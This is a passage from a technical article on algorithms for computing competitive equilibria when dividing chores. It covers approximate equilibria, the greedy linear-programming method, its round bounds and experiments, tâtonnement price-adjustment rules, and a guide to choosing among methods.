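| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1, 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.125, 1.125 and 0.75 | 1.125 and 2.25 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 1.5, 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 2 and 3 |

The choice doesn't change in the third round, so these are equilibrium prices. When we fill the requirements in order, agent 1 gets two thirds of a, agent 2 gets the rest of a and half of b, and agent 3 gets the rest of b and all of c.

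The chosen agents only move down the list, so with m − 1 boundaries and n agents there are fewer than nm rounds. Each round takes O(n + m) operations, for a total of O(nm(n + m)). The algorithm also works when the earning requirements are unequal.

The algorithm returns only one equilibrium, and the arbitrary order of the input can determine which one. In the running example, it returns disutilities of 3/4 and 3/2 if the input lists a first, and 3/2 and 3/4 if it lists b first. It never returns the equilibrium in which both agents have a disutility of 1, because it always makes an agent indifferent at the boundary. With only two agents, it is better to list all the equilibria and choose one.

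### What counts as approximate

For most larger problems, the available guarantees are for approximate equilibria. Chaudhury and colleagues use a definition from Boodaghians and colleagues, which lets each agent's earnings and the total amount done of each bad vary between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε). An agent's share may also be slightly worse than the best one, but every bundle that earns at least as much must have at least 1 − ε times the share's disutility.

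In a strongly approximate equilibrium, only the agents' earnings may differ from what an exact equilibrium requires. Every bad is fully allocated, and each agent's share is optimal given what it earns.

The strong version is good enough for most purposes. It is an exact equilibrium for slightly unequal earning requirements, so the division is exactly efficient. It also limits envy. Agent i's share earns at most 1/(1 − ε) and any other agent's share earns at least 1 − ε, so i's disutility from its own share is at most 1/(1 − ε)² times its disutility from the other share. If ε is 0.01, its own share is at most about 2% worse.

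An approximate equilibrium can be far from any exact one. In an example adapted from Chaudhury and colleagues, agent 1 has disutility 1 for bad a and 100 for bad b, and agent 2 has disutility 0.99 for a and 1.01 for b.

| | Prices of a and b | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Disutilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | 0.02 and 1.98 | All of a, 0.495 of b | 0.505 of b | 50.5 and 0.51 |
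| Strongly approximate, ε = 0.01 | 0.99 and 1.01 | All of a | All of b | 1 and 1.01 |

In the unique exact equilibrium, agent 1 does almost half of a chore that agent 1 hates. The approximate equilibrium removes nearly all of agent 1's disutility and raises agent 2's to 1% above the fair share of 1, so many groups would prefer it.

If a group needs an exact equilibrium, it can keep the approximate solution's pattern of who does what and look for the prices and earnings that fit this pattern with the smallest error. This is a linear program, because all the conditions are linear once the pattern is fixed. If the error is zero, the result is exact. In the example above, the smallest error for the second row's pattern is 0.01, so an exact equilibrium needs a different pattern.

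The linear program always succeeds if the approximation is accurate enough, because its smallest error is either zero or above a limit that depends on the length of the input. That limit can be extremely small, but a method whose running time grew only with the number of digits of accuracy could still find exact equilibria in polynomial time. The hardness theorem therefore makes such a method unlikely for arbitrary earning requirements. Kroer and colleagues prove a similar result directly for convex CES disutilities, which are nonlinear. The methods below instead take time that grows with 1/ε².

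### The greedy method

Chaudhury and colleagues search for an equilibrium among prices that add up to n by solving one linear program per round.

1. Choose positive prices that add up to n, such as n/m for every bad. Compute each agent's highest pay per unit of disutility, β_i = max_a p_a/d_ia.
2. Find new prices q_a and new rates γ_i that minimize Σ_i γ_i/β_i, subject to q_a ≤ d_ia γ_i for every agent and bad and Σ_a q_a = n.
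3. If the minimum is n, stop, because the old prices are equilibrium prices. Otherwise, replace the old prices and rates with the new ones and repeat step 2.
4. Read the shares from the multipliers on the constraints q_a ≤ d_ia γ_i, and scale them so that each bad is fully done.

The method is called greedy because it moves all the way to the solution of each linear program. Methods of this type, known as Frank–Wolfe methods, usually have to stop partway to avoid overshooting. This isn't necessary here, because the logarithm lies below its tangent, so

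−Σ_i log γ_i ≥ −Σ_i log β_i + n − Σ_i γ_i/β_i.

The old rates would give Σ_i γ_i/β_i = n, so any better solution increases Ψ. Each linear program has a solution at a corner of the set of allowed prices and rates. There are finitely many corners and Ψ never falls, so the method eventually stops at an exact equilibrium.

In the running example, if the method starts at prices of 1.1 and 0.9, the rates equal those prices. The linear program therefore minimizes γ_1/1.1 + γ_2/0.9, and its solution has prices of 4/3 and 2/3. The next linear program can't improve on them, so the method stops. Starting from 0.9 and 1.1 would give the equilibrium with the two prices swapped, and starting from 1 and 1 would make the method stop there immediately.

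The starting prices can therefore determine who benefits. The three agents with disutilities of (1, 3), (1, 1) and (5, 1) have five equilibria, with prices of a between 0.75 and 2.5. If the price of a starts strictly between 1 and 2, the method ends at 1.5, where every agent has a disutility of 2/3. If it starts above 2, the method ends at 2.5, where agent 3 has a disutility of 2 and the others have 0.4. A site that uses this method should fix the starting prices in advance. Equal starting prices give the even outcome in both examples.

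### How many rounds it takes

Chaudhury and colleagues prove that, for equal budgets, the greedy method finds a strongly approximate equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to n/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. The corresponding bounds are n³/ε² for the exterior-point method of Boodaghians and colleagues and nm/ε² for a combinatorial method from 2022. Each round of those two methods also requires solving a nonlinear convex problem.

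The bound holds because Ψ rises by at least ε²/2.3 in every round that doesn't yet have an approximate equilibrium. If Ψ must rise by 100 in total and ε is 0.01, the bound is 2.3 million rounds. In the experiments, the method usually needed between 10 and 30 rounds, even to reach an error of at most one in a million, which Chaudhury and colleagues count as exact.

Tests of the greedy method used 3,500 generated problems with equal budgets and as many chores as agents, from 2 to 300 of each. The disutilities came from five distributions: uniform, log-normal, truncated normal, exponential, and whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The method solved every problem on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, typically in less than a minute for the larger ones. It also solved every problem in another set with 100 agents and up to 1,000 chores.

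The exterior-point method starts with disutilities too low for any division to produce. In each round, it finds the nearest feasible profile and uses the direction towards it to choose the next profile. On the problems it solved, it took about as many rounds as the greedy method but was slower, sometimes taking two to four times as long. It failed on many problems, including all of the largest ones for some distributions. The failures came from small errors in the solver, which can point the method in the wrong direction when the current profile is almost feasible. A more accurate solver might therefore reduce the failures.

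A second test used real bids by 596 reviewers on papers submitted to a 2021 conference on multi-agent systems. Chaudhury and colleagues converted "yes", "maybe", no response, "no" and "conflict" into disutilities of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 4,000. Both methods solved every problem, and the average number of rounds was only 3.5 even with 300 reviewers and 300 papers. These problems are unusually easy because most reviewers have many papers with a disutility of 1. When the researchers added small random amounts to the disutilities, the greedy method still solved every problem in under 15 seconds, but the exterior-point method often failed.

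No polynomial bound is known for the number of rounds the greedy method needs to reach an exact equilibrium. Each linear program takes polynomial time, so the hardness theorem implies that some problems with unequal requirements need more than polynomially many rounds, unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time. In 2024, Chaudhury and colleagues suggested looking for such problems, and the markets built in the 2026 proofs are natural candidates.

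### Adjusting pay by trial and error

The methods so far need a list of everyone's disutilities. A group could instead announce the pay for each chore, see how much of each chore people offer to do, and adjust the pay, a process economists call tâtonnement.

Let y_a be the amount of chore a that remains undone at the current prices, which is negative if people offer to do too much. *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for adjusting prices with a step size η. The table applies each rule to the running example with η = 0.5 and prices of 1.1 and 0.9, at which y_a is 0.091 and y_b is −0.111.

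| Rule | New price of a | New prices of a and b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | p_a + η y_a | 1.145 and 0.844 | 1.99 |
| Relative | p_a + η(y_a − average y) | 1.151 and 0.849 | 2 |
| Multiplicative | p_a(1 + η y_a) | 1.15 and 0.85 | 2 |

The naive rule can diverge because the sum of the prices drifts away from n. The relative rule prevents this, but someone has to collect the figures for all the chores and average them. The multiplicative rule needs no coordinator, because whoever sets a chore's price needs to know only its current price and how much of the chore remains undone.

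The multiplicative rule keeps the sum of the prices at n. The value of the unfinished work, Σ_a p_a y_a, is the total pay on offer minus what the agents earn. If the prices add up to n, this value is n − n = 0, so the price changes cancel.

The price sum therefore stays at n without adjustment, provided it starts there. If the prices instead add up to n + e, the unfinished work is worth e and the next sum is n + (1 + η)e, so the error grows in every round. With η = 0.1, an error of 0.001 grows to almost 14 after 100 rounds. Rounding errors grow in the same way, so a program that uses this rule should rescale the prices from time to time. Real chore managers would also need to rescale them whenever someone joined or left.

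Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the multiplicative rule converges to an equilibrium for a wide class of disutilities, including linear ones, if the step sizes shrink suitably. They bound the number of steps only for convex CES disutilities, which exclude the linear case, and the bound is again proportional to 1/ε². In their experiments, the rule was often about ten times as fast as the relative rule.

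### Which method to use

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the items are goods or bads, and then on the size of the problem. If there are both goods and bads, a linear program must first be solved to determine whether the problem is positive, null or negative. The convex method can then solve positive problems. For negative ones, Garg and McGlaughlin's algorithm is fast if there are few agents or few items, and an earlier pivoting method, related to the simplex algorithm for linear programs, has solved problems with 10 to 20 agents and 10 to 20 items.

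| Problem | Method | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Convex solver, or a combinatorial method for exact fractions | The unique competitive utilities |
| Two agents or two bads | Test the short list of candidates | Every equilibrium |
| Three or four agents, or as few bads | Enumerate patterns | Every equilibrium |
| Bads with two characteristics | Rank-two algorithm | One exact equilibrium, quickly at any size |
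| Other bads, up to hundreds of agents and 1,000 bads | Greedy method | One equilibrium, usually to six decimal places |
| Bads with no list of disutilities | Multiplicative price adjustment | One approximate equilibrium |
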